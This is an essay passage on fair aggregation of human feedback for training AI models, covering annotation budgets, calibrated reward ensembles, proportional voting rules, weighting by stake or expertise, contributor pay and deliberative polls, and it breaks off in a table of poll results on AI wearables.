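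It first gives each person a score for how well the data represent them:

$$U_i = 1 - \text{average squared error of the labels for person } i$$

A real answer has no error, so buying one raises that person's score. The method then combines everyone's scores into a measure of welfare,

$$J = \sum_i w_i \frac{(U_i + \varepsilon)^{\rho}}{\rho}$$

where $w_i$ is the priority the developer gives to person $i$, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant, 0.5 in the experiments. If $\rho = 1$, the method maximises the weighted average score. Lower values of $\rho$ put more weight on people with low scores (at exactly zero, a logarithm replaces the power). At each step, the method buys the answer that would raise estimated welfare most and updates that person's score.

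Suppose Mia and Leo each have ten comparisons and the developer can buy five answers. Each of the AI's guesses about Mia has an expected squared error of 0.3, so her score is 0.70. Five of its guesses about Leo are perfect and the other five each have an expected squared error of 0.5, so his score is 0.75. Replacing an imperfect guess with an answer raises Mia's score by 0.03 or Leo's by 0.05.

| Goal | Answers bought from Mia | Answers bought from Leo | Mia's score | Leo's score | Average |
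|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average ($\rho = 1$) | 0 | 5 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Compromise ($\rho = -5$) | 2 | 3 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Highest minimum score | 4 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The answers that raise the average most all come from Leo, although Mia is worse represented. With $\rho = -5$, the method alternates between them. It asks Leo first, which raises his score and makes the next gain for Mia worth slightly more.

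The choice of $\rho$ mattered less in the experiments than in the example. The researchers collected 20% of the answers in four collections of simulated people from different regions. With equal priorities, changing $\rho$ from 1 to −5 raised the average score of the worst-represented tenth by only 0.08 to 0.29 points out of 100. One likely reason is that the largest errors tend to occur for badly represented people, so a method that targets large errors already selects these people often.

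Doubling the priority of a chosen group had a much larger effect. With $\rho = 1$, it raised the group's score by nine to ten points, and the group received over a third of the budget despite containing a tenth of the people. The researchers picked the group at random, but a real developer would have to decide who deserved the extra priority.

The researchers then trained models on the resulting data. They measured the gap in predicting preferences between a model trained entirely on guesses and one trained entirely on the correct labels, and how much of that gap each method recovered. With answers for 20% of comparisons, their method recovered 75% to 86% of the average gap, while the best rival method they trained recovered 50% to 59%. In absolute terms, the advantage over that rival was only 0.3 to 0.5 points, so the whole gap was probably no more than about three points. In the two collections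 where they tried four combinations of priorities, each measure of the trained model's performance on people in its training data varied by at most 0.13 points.

The people in these experiments were role-played characters, and their "human" answers came from datasets of synthetic preferences. Thirteen human raters judged how well a sample of responses suited the characters, and they preferred the new method's responses to those from random selection. It is not yet known whether the method finds real people whom AI models misunderstand.

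The method may miss some people's views because it can't measure the true errors before buying answers. It estimates them from the predictions of three other AI models. Suppose the first model gives a 90% chance that someone prefers X. If the other three put the chance at 30% on average, the estimated error is 0.57 and the question will probably be asked. If their average is also 90%, the estimated error is only 0.09. If that person actually prefers Y, the true error is 0.81, but the question may never be asked. Ding and colleagues prove that their selection is optimal for estimated welfare, but this doesn't help people whose preferences all the models get wrong in the same way. Spending part of the budget on randomly chosen questions would give such people some chance of being heard.

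### Matching a split with several reward functions

After collecting the votes, the operator still needs a model that represents them. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward model with an ensemble, a small collection of reward functions. The ensemble is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of responses, the share of its functions that prefer one response equals the share of people who do. This has the same aim as the distribution target for Shapley payments, but applies to what the model learns rather than to contributors' pay.

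If function $j$ has weight $\alpha_j$, the ensemble's share for X over Y is

$$\hat p = \sum_j \alpha_j \, \mathbf{1}[r_j(X) > r_j(Y)]$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if function $j$ scores X higher and 0 otherwise. The ensemble is $\varepsilon$-calibrated if the squared difference between $\hat p$ and the true share averages at most $\varepsilon$ over all pairs.

Ten equally weighted reward functions can match a seven-to-three split exactly if seven score X higher and three score Y higher. Then $\hat p$ is 0.7 and the error is zero. If eight scored X higher, the squared error would be 0.01, and if all ten did, it would be 0.09. After matching the split, a developer can train a separate chatbot on each function and pick one at random for each request. If each chatbot gives the response its function scores higher, users see Y 30% of the time. The developer could also show several of the chatbots'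 answers or let users choose a chatbot.

Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of functions needed for a given accuracy doesn't depend on the population's size, though ten would not be enough to copy a large population exactly. In a simple version of the argument, we draw $k$ people at random and give each a reward function that matches their preferences. If a share $p$ of the population prefers X, the expected squared error is $p(1-p)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. Some draw must do at least as well as the average, so 25 functions are enough for an average squared error of 0.01, or an error of about ten percentage points on a typical pair.

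The theorem guarantees that a good small ensemble exists but doesn't provide a way to find it. Finding a perfectly calibrated one is computationally intractable in general (unless P = NP), even for a single question when the true shares are known. The researchers therefore train one reward model at a time, each on the errors that remain after the previous ones. In tests on four datasets with up to eight models, two to four models usually beat the best possible single function that always sides with the majority, and the gains levelled off at around six.

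That comparison is fair for a system that always gives its highest-scoring response, but it doesn't show that the ensemble beats a single reward model whose scores already predict a 70% vote for X. The method also needs individual votes, which developers don't always publish. Xu and colleagues note that one of the four datasets, HelpSteer2, originally included only average scores.

Calibration also gives small groups little protection, because the error is an average of squares and they barely affect it. If 3% of people dissent on every pair and the ensemble leaves them out, the squared error is only 0.0009. Social choice theory has principles, such as justified representation, that guarantee some representation to any sufficiently large group with shared preferences, but average calibration provides no such guarantee.

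The researchers also show how to remove "outlier" functions, which disagree with the population far more than necessary, with a limited loss of calibration. They want to avoid training a chatbot on views that most people would strongly reject. But a function can be an outlier just by being unpopular. If the same two groups split 90 to 10 on every pair, the majority's function disagrees with a random person 10% of the time and the minority's function 90% of the time. A rule that removed functions with more than five times the lowest possible disagreement would remove the minority's function, whether its members wanted something dangerous or merely preferred blunt answers.

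Votes on pairs also don't determine whether an ensemble contains a consistent minority. If two pairs both split seven to three, the same three functions could be in the minority on both, or a different three on each, and both ensembles would be perfectly calibrated. Votes on pairs don't determine how people rank three responses either. Suppose half of people rank them X, Y, Z and half rank them Z, Y, X. Every pair splits evenly, and Y is nobody's favourite. If people were instead spread evenly over all six possible rankings, every pair would still split evenly, but Y would be the favourite of a third of them. Halpern and colleagues conclude that learning about larger sets would require asking people to rank more than two responses or pick the best of several. They also caution that on highly contested questions, a neutral answer or a refusal may be better than reproducing the split.

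### When nobody offers the response a minority wants

A ballot can hide a minority view as effectively as a screening test can. If both options, X and Y, are tactful, the three people who want bluntness can't express that preference, and their votes may split in a way that looks random.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four responses to everyday requests, including some the researchers had written to reflect different values. For example, one grieving person might want a reply that affirms their faith, while another might want a secular one. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models. People's preferences varied widely within every country, but nearly all the models' English responses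 leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and they matched only 41% of people's preferences.

The percentage may overstate how poorly typical responses suit people, because the main analysis left out cases where a participant chose the ordinary response from Meta's Llama 3.3 model, one of the four options. Newer models may also behave differently. The evidence that each model's responses lack variety is stronger. When the researchers sampled four responses from a model independently, on average only 15% of the sets included one with traditional values and 30% included one that emphasised security.

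Asking a model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" all at once raised these figures to 60% and 53%. It also made the data much more useful for training models towards each set of values, with another AI model choosing the preferred responses. Fine-tuning on independently sampled responses hardly worked, even when they came from 21 different models. Models trained on the varied responses from one model beat the originals about 70% to 90% of the time.

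The researchers used varied responses to collect the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are not in English. Annotators received a fixed hourly rate of $28 to $90, depending on their country and education, so an unpopular preference didn't reduce their pay. The researchers checked quality with training, attention tests and audits of written explanations.

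Annotators explained their choices for 44% of comparisons. These explanations could help identify why people disagree, which agreement scores can't do. For example, a nurse who writes that a dose is unsafe is easy to distinguish from someone who prefers a blunt tone. At least ten people also answered each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can observe a split like seven to three instead of guessing it from one or two votes.

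The approach still depends on what the model treats as "diverse values". The researchers checked two broad dimensions from international surveys of values, and a preference outside them could still be missing from all four responses.

### Predicting what each person thinks

With enough answers from each contributor, a developer could try to model people individually instead of averaging their answers. Researchers call this a *perspectivist* approach. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 such algorithms on 46 English datasets. Each algorithm used some of a person's ratings of short texts to predict that person's other ratings.

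The algorithms predicted people's ratings less accurately the more those people disagreed with others. Each additional standard deviation of disagreement raised the average squared error in predicting a person's ratings by 0.025, as a fraction of the squared width of the rating scale (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.033). On a scale from 0 to 100, that is an increase of about 250. The pattern held when the researchers left out any one family of algorithms, and when they resampled the groups of datasets.

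Some of this is probably unavoidable. An algorithm that knows little about a person will guess something close to the average, which works best for people near the average. People who answer carelessly also tend to disagree with others and are hard for any algorithm to predict. The study can't separate them from people with consistent but unusual opinions.

The researchers found no reliable benefit in prediction accuracy for people who supplied more ratings. They had expected one, as we would if unusual opinions were a problem only because the algorithms had too little evidence. The estimated effect of leaving more texts unrated was 0.001, with an interval from −0.001 to 0.003. However, they compared different people, and those who rate more may differ in other ways. A better test would train the same algorithm on 10, 50 and 200 ratings from the same dissenter.

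The datasets may also understate the problem. One of the 46 is *DynaSent*, whose creators had already removed the workers who disagreed most.

Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that dataset creators who want accurate models could focus on guidelines that increase agreement, though they didn't test this. Clearer guidelines would help where people had misunderstood the task. But if the guidelines told people who like blunt answers to prefer tactful ones, the models would get better at predicting the ratings but worse at predicting what those people want.

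## Whether influence should be equal, proportional or earned

Operators usually have practical reasons for weighting or screening contributors, such as accuracy and cost. But those reasons don't determine how much say three people who prefer Y ought to have when seven others prefer X. Political philosophers face the same problem with elections and defend three main answers. Everyone could have equal influence, people could have influence in proportion to their numbers or their stake in the decision, or those who know more could earn more influence.

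### Extra votes for people who know more

The Victorian philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *Considerations on Representative Government* that everyone affected by a decision should have a voice in it, but not an equal voice. When two people with a joint interest disagree, one has to give way, and Mill thought it more unjust if that was the person with better judgment. He suggested giving two or more votes to foremen, bankers, university graduates and members of the professions, among others.

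Mill's proposal, known as plural voting, had strict conditions. Almost everyone would have at least one vote, because Mill thought that excluding people insulted them, while giving them a smaller say only acknowledged that others knew more. Even the poorest person could claim extra votes by passing an exam. Mill refused to tie votes to wealth, except as a stopgap, because getting rich depends so much on luck. He also insisted that people with extra votes must never have enough to outvote everyone else. If three people in a group of ten qualified, they could have two votes each, giving them six against the others' seven, but not three each, which would give them nine.

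Mill expected manual labourers to outnumber everyone else and feared that they would pass laws in their own interest, so he wanted a counterweight to protect the minority. Reliability scores based on agreement do the opposite by giving extra weight to the majority. Mill's argument supports giving the nurse more say about a dose of medicine, but offers little support for giving the seven more say because they agree with one another.

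The philosopher Jason Brennan, in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, would take the vote away from people who can't pass a test of basic political knowledge. Brennan compares voters to a jury. If jurors ignored the evidence, or convicted a defendant for being a Muslim, it would be wrong to enforce their verdict, even if most other juries did their job well. Voters also hold power over people who can't refuse to obey, so Brennan thinks those people have a right to competent voters.

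In a feedback system, Mill's proposal would change contributors' weight and Brennan's would change their standing. Golden questions are a reasonable equivalent of Brennan's exam, since they can catch people who don't read the responses. A test of agreement with the majority is more like an exam whose answer key comes from one party's supporters. Brennan warns that parties and interest groups might try to capture the exam, and suggests trying it in one US state first.

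### Equal votes and the objection to ranking people

The best-known formal result about equal votes comes from May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*. Hansen (2009) summarises the set-up in *A set of independent necessary and sufficient conditions for simple majority decision*. Each person reports 1 for X, −1 for Y or 0 for indifference, and a rule turns the reports into a single result of 1, −1 or 0.

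May's theorem shows that simple majority voting is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets four conditions. The rule must always give exactly one result. Swapping two people's ballots must not change the result, a condition called *anonymity*. If everyone reverses their ballot, the result must reverse too. And if an option is tied or ahead and somebody moves towards it, that option must win.

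A weighted vote violates anonymity because the result depends on who casts each ballot. Suppose a nurse has three votes and four other people have one each. If the nurse and one other person choose Y, Y wins by four votes to three. If the nurse swaps ballots with someone who chose X, X wins by five to two, although there are still three ballots for X and two for Y.

However, May assumed anonymity without arguing for it, and somebody who agrees with Mill would reject it. The theorem also assumes that the rule gives a single definite result. An operator could instead draw one ballot at random, which treats everyone equally and gives the three people who prefer Y a 30% chance of getting it. According to Brennan, the philosopher David Estlund considers a lottery or a coin flip just as fair in principle as a majority vote. If so, fairness alone can't justify majority rule.

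Estlund argues against giving people extra votes because they are wiser, though he doesn't set out to defend equal votes as such. He accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know more about which ones are better, but he denies that this knowledge gives them authority. A nutritionist may know what you should eat but has no right to make you eat it. Estlund (2009), in *Reply to Commentators*, holds that a political arrangement needs a justification that all "qualified" points of view could accept, where "qualified" means roughly what other philosophers call "reasonable". Giving a group extra votes therefore requires a claim about its members that no qualified person could reject, and Estlund thinks that no ranking of people's competence meets this standard.

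Education is a good test case because few people deny that it improves judgment. But Estlund points out that American graduates were once overwhelmingly white, male, wealthy and Christian, and the harm from their shared blind spots could have outweighed the benefit of their education. Even if an operator corrected for race and class, the educated group might still have biases that nobody had thought to check for, and Estlund counts this suspicion as a reasonable objection to giving it more influence. He admits that his argument goes no further and that he relies partly on the conviction that literacy tests for voters would be wrong even without any known bias.

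Brennan replies that voting ages would fail the same standard. Some 17-year-olds are better informed than many adults, yet most people accept an imperfect age cutoff. Brennan also says that the case for a test requires only that incompetent people not rule, not that experts do.

This reply works well for clear cases of incompetence. It is hard to reasonably object to removing somebody who clicks without reading. But the reply gives much weaker support for fine distinctions, such as weighting one careful contributor eight times as heavily as another because of a record of agreement.

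Another critic, Yuval Eylon, argues that a permanent majority is as troubling as a group with extra votes. Estlund answers that members of a majority have no more votes than anyone else and are a group only because they vote the same way. Someone who merely loses a vote can't ask "why them and not me?", but someone with fewer votes can. A contributor with a low reliability weight can ask it too, and "because you disagreed with them" is a poor answer unless somebody has checked who was right.

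Estlund's standard is for governments, which can force people to obey. A contributor can stop rating and a user can switch to another chatbot, so his objection has less force for a feedback system, though it still has some. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* that the freedom to leave is a poor substitute for a say when a decision has to reflect people's interests in a complex way. Someone who leaves also tells the operator very little about what they wanted.

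An operator may be able to give knowledgeable people more influence without ranking anybody. Landa and Pevnick (2019) argue that a well-functioning representative democracy already produces a kind of rule by the able, through mechanisms that avoid both the disagreement about who is competent and the worry about hidden biases. An operator could let contributors choose whose judgment to follow on medical questions. If six of the ten chose the nurse, she would have seven votes, and each of the six would have had an equal part in giving her that extra influence.

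### Why equal votes can leave a minority with no power

The Shapley value can also measure voting power, and is then called the Shapley-Shubik index. We imagine voters joining one side in every possible order. A voter's power is the fraction of those orders in which that voter turns a losing side into a winning one. When ten people vote separately and six votes are needed to win, each has a power of 1/10, so any three of them together have 3/10.

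That calculation treats every order as equally likely, as if we knew nothing about who agrees with whom. Suppose instead that seven people always vote together and the other three always vote together. The two blocs then act as two voters. The seven win whether they join first or second, so they have a power of 1 and the three have a power of 0, even though everyone has the same number of votes.

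The three regain power if the seven split into blocs of four and three, because any two blocs can then win together. Each bloc has a power of 1/3. Equal votes therefore protect minorities fairly well when people form different alliances on different questions, but give no protection to a minority that always faces the same united majority.

Extra votes can't give the three their fair share of a single decision either. With fewer than 2⅓ votes each, they always lose to the seven, and with more than that they always win. Brighouse and Fleurbaey note that rules of this kind can divide power between two voters in only three ways: all to the first, all to the second, or equally, as when both must agree.

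Estlund doesn't think a minority that keeps losing has necessarily suffered a wrong. If a small group wants the state to enforce its religion, nobody should arrange for it to win occasionally. He cares about whether the laws treat the minority unjustly, and he sees no reason to improve a minority's chances unless this would lead to better results.

This argument is persuasive for laws, but it doesn't justify ignoring the three people who like blunt answers. A chatbot's tone is good to the extent that it suits its users, so serving all ten is itself a better result than serving only seven. An operator that can't split a single decision can spread influence over several. It could let the three decide three questions out of every ten, for example, or choose several things at once and let each group have some of them.

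### Proportional representation in a set of guidelines

Mill distinguished democracy that represents everyone from democracy that represents only the majority, and he wanted outnumbered opinions to be heard and to have a chance of winning people over by argument. He favoured proportional representation in Parliament, and would have kept plural voting even if proportional representation had worked as well as he hoped.

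Suppose the ten contributors have to choose five guidelines for a chatbot. Seven approve of the same five guidelines about tact, and the other three approve of five guidelines about bluntness. Under plain approval voting, the five guidelines with the most approvals win, so all five winners are about tact.

*Proportional approval voting* gives each person diminishing credit for further guidelines that they like. The first one counts as 1, the second as 1/2, the third as 1/3 and so on. If $m_i(W)$ is the number of guidelines in the set $W$ that person $i$ approves of, the rule chooses the set with the highest value of

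$$\sum_i \left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{m_i(W)}\right)$$

where a person who approves of none of them adds nothing.

| Tact guidelines | Bluntness guidelines | Credit from the seven | Credit from the three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 15.98 | 0 | 15.98 |
| 4 | 1 | 14.58 | 3.00 | 17.58 |
| 3 | 2 | 12.83 | 4.50 | 17.33 |

The best set has four guidelines about tact and one about bluntness. A fifth guideline about tact would add 7/5, or 1.4, to the total, while the first one about bluntness adds 3. The three people who favor bluntness get 20% of the guidelines instead of 30%, because their exact share of the five would be one and a half guidelines. If each camp had ten guidelines it liked and the group chose ten in all, the rule would divide them seven to three.

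*Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2014) turns the underlying idea into a test for voting rules. Suppose $n$ people choose $k$ winners. A set of winners provides *justified representation* if, in every group of at least $n/k$ people who all approve of the same option, at least one person approves of a winner. Here $n/k$ is 10/5, so any two people who agree on a guideline are a large enough group. The result of plain approval voting fails the test, because three people agree on five guidelines but none of the three approves of any winner.

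Aziz and colleagues prove that proportional approval voting always passes. A faster version, which picks winners one at a time, can fail, although it also chooses four and one in this example.

Larger groups may deserve more than one winner. *Proportional Representation in Approval-based Committee Voting and Beyond* (2018) sets out a stronger condition, under which a group of at least $\ell \times n/k$ people who agree on $\ell$ options must have at least $\ell$ winners that some member approves of. This guarantees the seven people three guidelines, since three require six people and four require eight. It guarantees the three people one. The fifth guideline is left open, so a division of three to two would also be acceptable.

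These guarantees depend on how much each person counts. If the operator first weights contributors by agreement, the three people's share of influence can fall from 30% to 5%, as in the earlier example of groups with different values, which is well below the one-fifth that guarantees a guideline. Proportional approval voting then represents people in proportion to their weights instead of their numbers. A fifth guideline about tact has a value of 95/5, or 19, while a first one about bluntness has a value of 5, so the three get no guideline.

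Much milder weighting can have the same effect. With two camps, proportional approval voting gives the smaller one a guideline if it has more than one-sixth of the influence, a slightly lower threshold than one-fifth. *Justified Representation* (2025) covers this lower threshold, called the Droop quota. In the earlier example, log-odds weights reduced the minority's influence to 15%, which is below one-sixth, when the groups differed on only a fifth of questions. An operator who wants proportional results therefore has to apply the rule to people's original votes or check how much the weights have changed each group's share.

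### Power in proportion to stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose that each person's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it, meaning how much the choice between the options affects their interests. On this view, equal votes are right in national elections because citizens have roughly equal stakes. When stakes are very unequal, equal votes can let people who are barely affected outvote people whose lives will change.

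Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, illustrate this with three people and three proposals. Each proposal would greatly benefit a different person and slightly inconvenience the other two. With equal votes, all three proposals fail by two to one. If votes are weighted by stake, and the person who benefits has a stake of 5 while the others have a stake of 1 each, all three pass by five to two, and everyone gets what matters most to them.

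Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove a more general result. Let $I_i(X)$ measure how well person $i$ would fare under X, and give that person a vote with the weight

$$w_i = \left|f(I_i(X)) - f(I_i(Y))\right|$$

The function $f$ determines how much priority to give to people who are badly off. If everyone votes for the option that is better for them, the weighted majority always picks the option with the higher total of $f(I_i)$, because the weight behind each option is the sum of what its supporters would gain from it. Since the rule ranks the options by a single total, majorities can't prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

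Suppose X presents information in a chart and Y presents it in plain text. Three of the ten contributors are blind and use software that reads the screen aloud. Each of them would score 1 under X and 16 under Y, while each of the other seven would score 36 under X and 25 under Y.

| Rule | Weight of each of the seven | Weight of each of the three | Total for X | Total for Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
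| Equal votes | 1 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Stakes, no priority | 11 | 15 | 77 | 45 |
| Stakes, priority to the worse-off ($f$ is the square root) | 1 | 3 | 7 | 9 |

Measuring stakes helps the three, but they win only if the operator also gives priority to people who are badly off. Angell and Huseby reject that priority because they think a person's weight should depend on how much the decision affects them relative to others, and that the pursuit of social justice shouldn't change it. Whoever chooses $f$ has much power over the result, as did whoever chose the utility function for Shapley payments.

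Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that we often know roughly how much a decision affects people without knowing which option they prefer. An operator may know, for instance, that page layout matters a great deal to blind users and still have to ask them which layout works best. This is their reply to the objection that nobody can measure stakes precisely, and that anyone who could wouldn't need a vote. They present the principle as a general guide, not an exact formula. Strong feelings alone don't earn extra weight, which removes one reason to exaggerate.

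Another worry is that rich people would get more votes because they own more. Angell and Huseby answer that a large sum of money isn't necessarily a large stake, and that a poor community could have more to lose from a new factory than its investor has to gain. They accept that some rich people would still have more influence than some poor people.

Angell and Huseby also discuss a rival proposal by Goodin and Tanasoca, who would give everyone the same total voting power to divide among the decisions that affect them. This could suit an operator who can't measure stakes. Suppose each of the ten contributors has 100 points, and the camps of seven and three disagree on 40 questions. The seven care equally about all 40, so together they spend 17.5 points on each. The three care about only ten, so together they spend 30 points on each of those and win them. Angell and Huseby object that equal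 totals are fair only when people's stakes are roughly equal overall. Contributors might also save points on questions they expect their side to win anyway.

The stakes principle is harder to apply to feedback than to elections, because the people who give feedback are often not the people it affects. An annotator may compare thousands of responses and never use the chatbot. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give no power to someone with no stake, except as a trustee for others. If contributors are trustees, their weights should reflect the users they represent. If half of users like blunt answers but only three of ten contributors do, each of those three should count 2⅓ times as much as each of the other seven.

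### Fair pay and fair influence

A contributor can deserve more pay without deserving more influence. Pay compensates someone for their work, and paying one person more needn't harm anyone else. Influence is a share of a fixed total, so more for one person means less for others, and the results also affect users who had no part in the work.

An operator could pay for results, for effort, or equally for equal work. Paying for results rewards the nurse who spots an unsafe dose, if somebody can verify the dose. It rewards or punishes the person who likes bluntness depending on the target, as with contributor C, whose pay for the same answer ranged from −$16 to $4. Paying for effort treats both people alike, but an operator can see only signs of effort, such as answers to golden questions. Equal pay also treats every viewpoint the same, but it doesn't reward care.

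Paying for results seems fair when the result can be checked and depends mostly on the contributor's skill. It makes much less sense for preferences, because someone who honestly reports an unusual taste has done the same work as someone who reports a common one.

An operator might still pay people for agreeing with the majority but give everyone's answers equal weight. This formally separates pay from influence, but the separation won't last if low pay drives people out. Suppose a platform starts with 700 contributors from the majority and 300 from the minority. Every month, 5% of the majority leave, while 15% of the minority leave because they earn less. The platform replaces everyone who leaves, and 30% of the replacements belong to the minority. Before long, the minority settles at 12.5% of contributors. Each answer still has equal weight, but the minority's influence has fallen by more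 than half, and it would no longer get one of the five guidelines.

Paying extra for rare answers would cause the reverse problem. If the majority left three times as fast as the minority, the minority would eventually make up 56% of contributors. The imbalance would probably be smaller than that, because the minority's bonus would shrink as its answers became more common.

The operator could restore the 30% by counting each remaining minority member more heavily, but the people who stayed may not be typical of those who left. They probably minded low pay less or disagreed with the majority less often. Filling quotas for each viewpoint would also help, but the operator would have to keep finding people willing to accept worse pay. Making sure that pay doesn't depend on viewpoint is simpler. Bonuses for golden questions meet this condition if both groups do equally well on them, so careful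 people can still earn more.

Pay can also affect influence by changing how much work people do. If the three respond to low pay by rating half as many items as everyone else, their share of ratings falls from 30% to 18%, even though every rating counts the same. Mill's objection to buying votes with property is relevant, because people who can afford to rate for longer get more say. An operator can avoid this by averaging each person's ratings before combining them, or by capping how many count.

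### Matching the principle to the question

Earned influence fits questions that have a correct answer somebody can check and that everyone wants to get right, such as whether a dose is safe. When interests differ, Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject extra formal power for experts but would let them influence a decision by persuading other voters. They accept that extra power may be appropriate when everyone has the same interests and only knowledge varies.

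When a question has no correct answer, the choice between equal and proportional influence depends on what the group is deciding. Equal votes suit a single choice that affects everyone about equally, such as the default language of a shared forum. Proportional representation is better when the result can be divided, as with a set of guidelines or several versions of a chatbot. When one group has far more at stake, as blind users do in page layout, that group should have more influence.

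Most comparisons between chatbot responses mix these kinds of questions. If X recommends an unsafe dose tactfully and Y recommends a safe dose bluntly, a single vote can't show whether people are judging the dose or the tone. An operator can ask about them separately. On the dose, if people's errors are independent, a nurse who is right 95% of the time has a log-odds weight of 2.94, slightly more than the combined 2.84 of seven people who are each right 60% of the time. Her extra weight should apply only to questions about doses, so on the tone she has one vote like everybody else.

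Some questions are harder to separate. Whether advice about fasting is too risky to show depends on how many readers it would harm and on how much harm is acceptable. People with good forecasting records could estimate the risk, say at one in 10,000, and everyone could then vote with equal weight on whether that is too high. The forecasters would still have some influence over the vote, because they would have to decide which harms to count.

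Somebody also has to decide whether a question is factual, and this can matter more than the weights. If a simple majority decides, the seven could declare that tact is part of "quality", treat the three as inaccurate, and reduce their weight. If both camps have to agree, the three could block expert weights even on a question with clear evidence. Brennan quotes Estlund, who says the difficulty is "knowing, and publicly justifying, which experts to rely on for which issues". Goyal and colleagues defend their method by saying that it aggregates information and isn't a vote, but that defence also depends on how the question was first classified.

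A reasonable test for giving some contributors more influence is whether someone can specify in advance how to check answers without relying on the contributors' own opinions. Sensors can show whether a road is congested, but there is no comparable way to check whether a response is too blunt. If people disagree about whether a check is fair, equal weights are the safer default, because unequal weights need a justification that the people who lose influence could accept.

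Defaulting to equal votes can reduce accuracy. In the earlier group of five with different abilities, it fell from 92.7% to 87.7%, a loss that could be far too large for medical questions. An operator might accept expert weights there even if some contributors object, provided that it publishes the check and lets those contributors challenge it. The people who would gain influence from expert weights shouldn't decide which questions get them. A random sample of users could decide instead, preferably after hearing both sides, as participants do in a deliberative poll.

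## Deliberative polls with random selection, flat payment and no required verdict

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, designed the deliberative poll to estimate what the public would think about an issue if people had time to study and discuss it. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, conventional polls capture surface impressions because most people have little reason to spend time on a public issue. An operator of a feedback system might also like the method because it collects judgments from hundreds of people without scoring any of them against the others.

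### How a deliberative poll works

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes the steps in a poll called America in One Room, which brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019.

The organisers start with a stratified random sample. They divide the population by characteristics such as age or region, then pick people at random within each group so that the sample resembles the population. Each person answers a first questionnaire before seeing any material. In Dallas, participants rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

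Participants then receive a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. Advisers with opposing views have checked the briefing for balance. The organisers assign people at random to small groups, which averaged 13 members in Dallas. A moderator takes each group through the competing arguments without hinting at a personal view. The groups also write questions for panels of experts who disagree with one another.

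At the end, everyone answers the same questionnaire again in confidence, and the organisers can publish the spread of opinion before and after. Where possible, a control group answers both questionnaires but is not briefed and does not take part in the discussions, which lets researchers subtract changes that would have happened anyway. For a European poll, Fishkin and Luskin also planned a questionnaire on arrival, which can help separate the effect of preparing for the event from that of attending it.

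### Why dissent costs nothing

Suppose the ten contributors who split seven to three over responses X and Y take part in such a poll. They receive a flat payment for attending, so the three who prefer Y earn as much as the other seven. Each person completes one final questionnaire, so the three supply 30% of the answers however little they say in the discussion. On Community Notes, by contrast, people who rate more notes have more say. Organisers may still weight the answers, for example by age if too few young people attend, but they don't weight them by agreement.

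Participants also have no group verdict to conform to. Nobody votes on the proposals, even by a show of hands, and moderators encourage people to discuss the arguments without announcing a final position. If seven people still prefer X at the end and three still prefer Y, the result is 70% to 30%.

Participants could still exaggerate, but in a sample of 500, one person who reports 10 instead of 7 raises the average rating by only 0.006 and doesn't change the percentage in favour. Someone might pretend to agree during the discussion to avoid an argument, but would gain nothing by pretending again in a confidential questionnaire. The remaining danger is that the majority talks the minority out of a view they had good reason to hold.

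### Changes of mind in America in One Room

Fishkin and his co-authors classed 26 of the 47 proposals as extremely polarised. On these, at least 15% of one party chose one end of the scale, at least 15% of the other party chose the opposite end, and most members of each party who had an opinion were on their own party's side. After the weekend, the two parties' average ratings were closer on 22 of the 26. On 20, the parties either moved significantly closer together than they did in the 844-person control group or ended up on the same side. The table gives the percentage of each party in favour of three of the proposals.

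| Proposal | Democrats, before | Democrats, after | Republicans, before | Republicans, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep protecting people whose parents brought them to the US illegally as children | 89% | 95% | 36% | 61% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific trade agreement | 66% | 88% | 23% | 62% |
| Give every newborn a government savings bond | 62% | 21% | 15% | 5% |

Republicans moved towards the Democrats on the first two and Democrats moved towards the Republicans on the third, so the event didn't push everyone towards one party. Members of each party also rated the other party an average of 13 or 14 points more warmly on a 100-point scale, while the control group's ratings barely changed.

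The savings bond lost two-thirds of its Democratic supporters. Participants' concerns about the cost of several economic proposals could reasonably explain the drop, but the percentages don't show who was persuaded by a good argument and who gave in. The 21% of Democrats and 5% of Republicans who still wanted the bond were in the minority, but they lost no money or influence by saying so.

Some of the results are less impressive than they look. Among people who began at 0 or 10, the parties moved closer on all 26 proposals, but someone at the end of a scale can only stay there or move towards the middle. Comparison with the control group largely corrects for this, and all 26 changes remained significant. But the comparison can't rule out that people willing to spend a weekend in Dallas were easier to persuade than people who only filled in a survey. Fishkin and colleagues also report that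 some effects faded, although participants' voting intentions still differed from the control group's more than a year later.

### Deliberative polls about AI

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab ran at least three deliberative polls on AI in late 2025. In one on AI wearables, organised with Meta, 319 Americans discussed glasses that can record and interpret their surroundings. The lab published the spread of opinion on each proposal (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026).

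| Proposal | | Oppose | In the middle | Support | Don't know or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The glasses always process the surroundings and decide alone what to record | Before | 54.7% | 13.8% | 18.2% | 13.3% |
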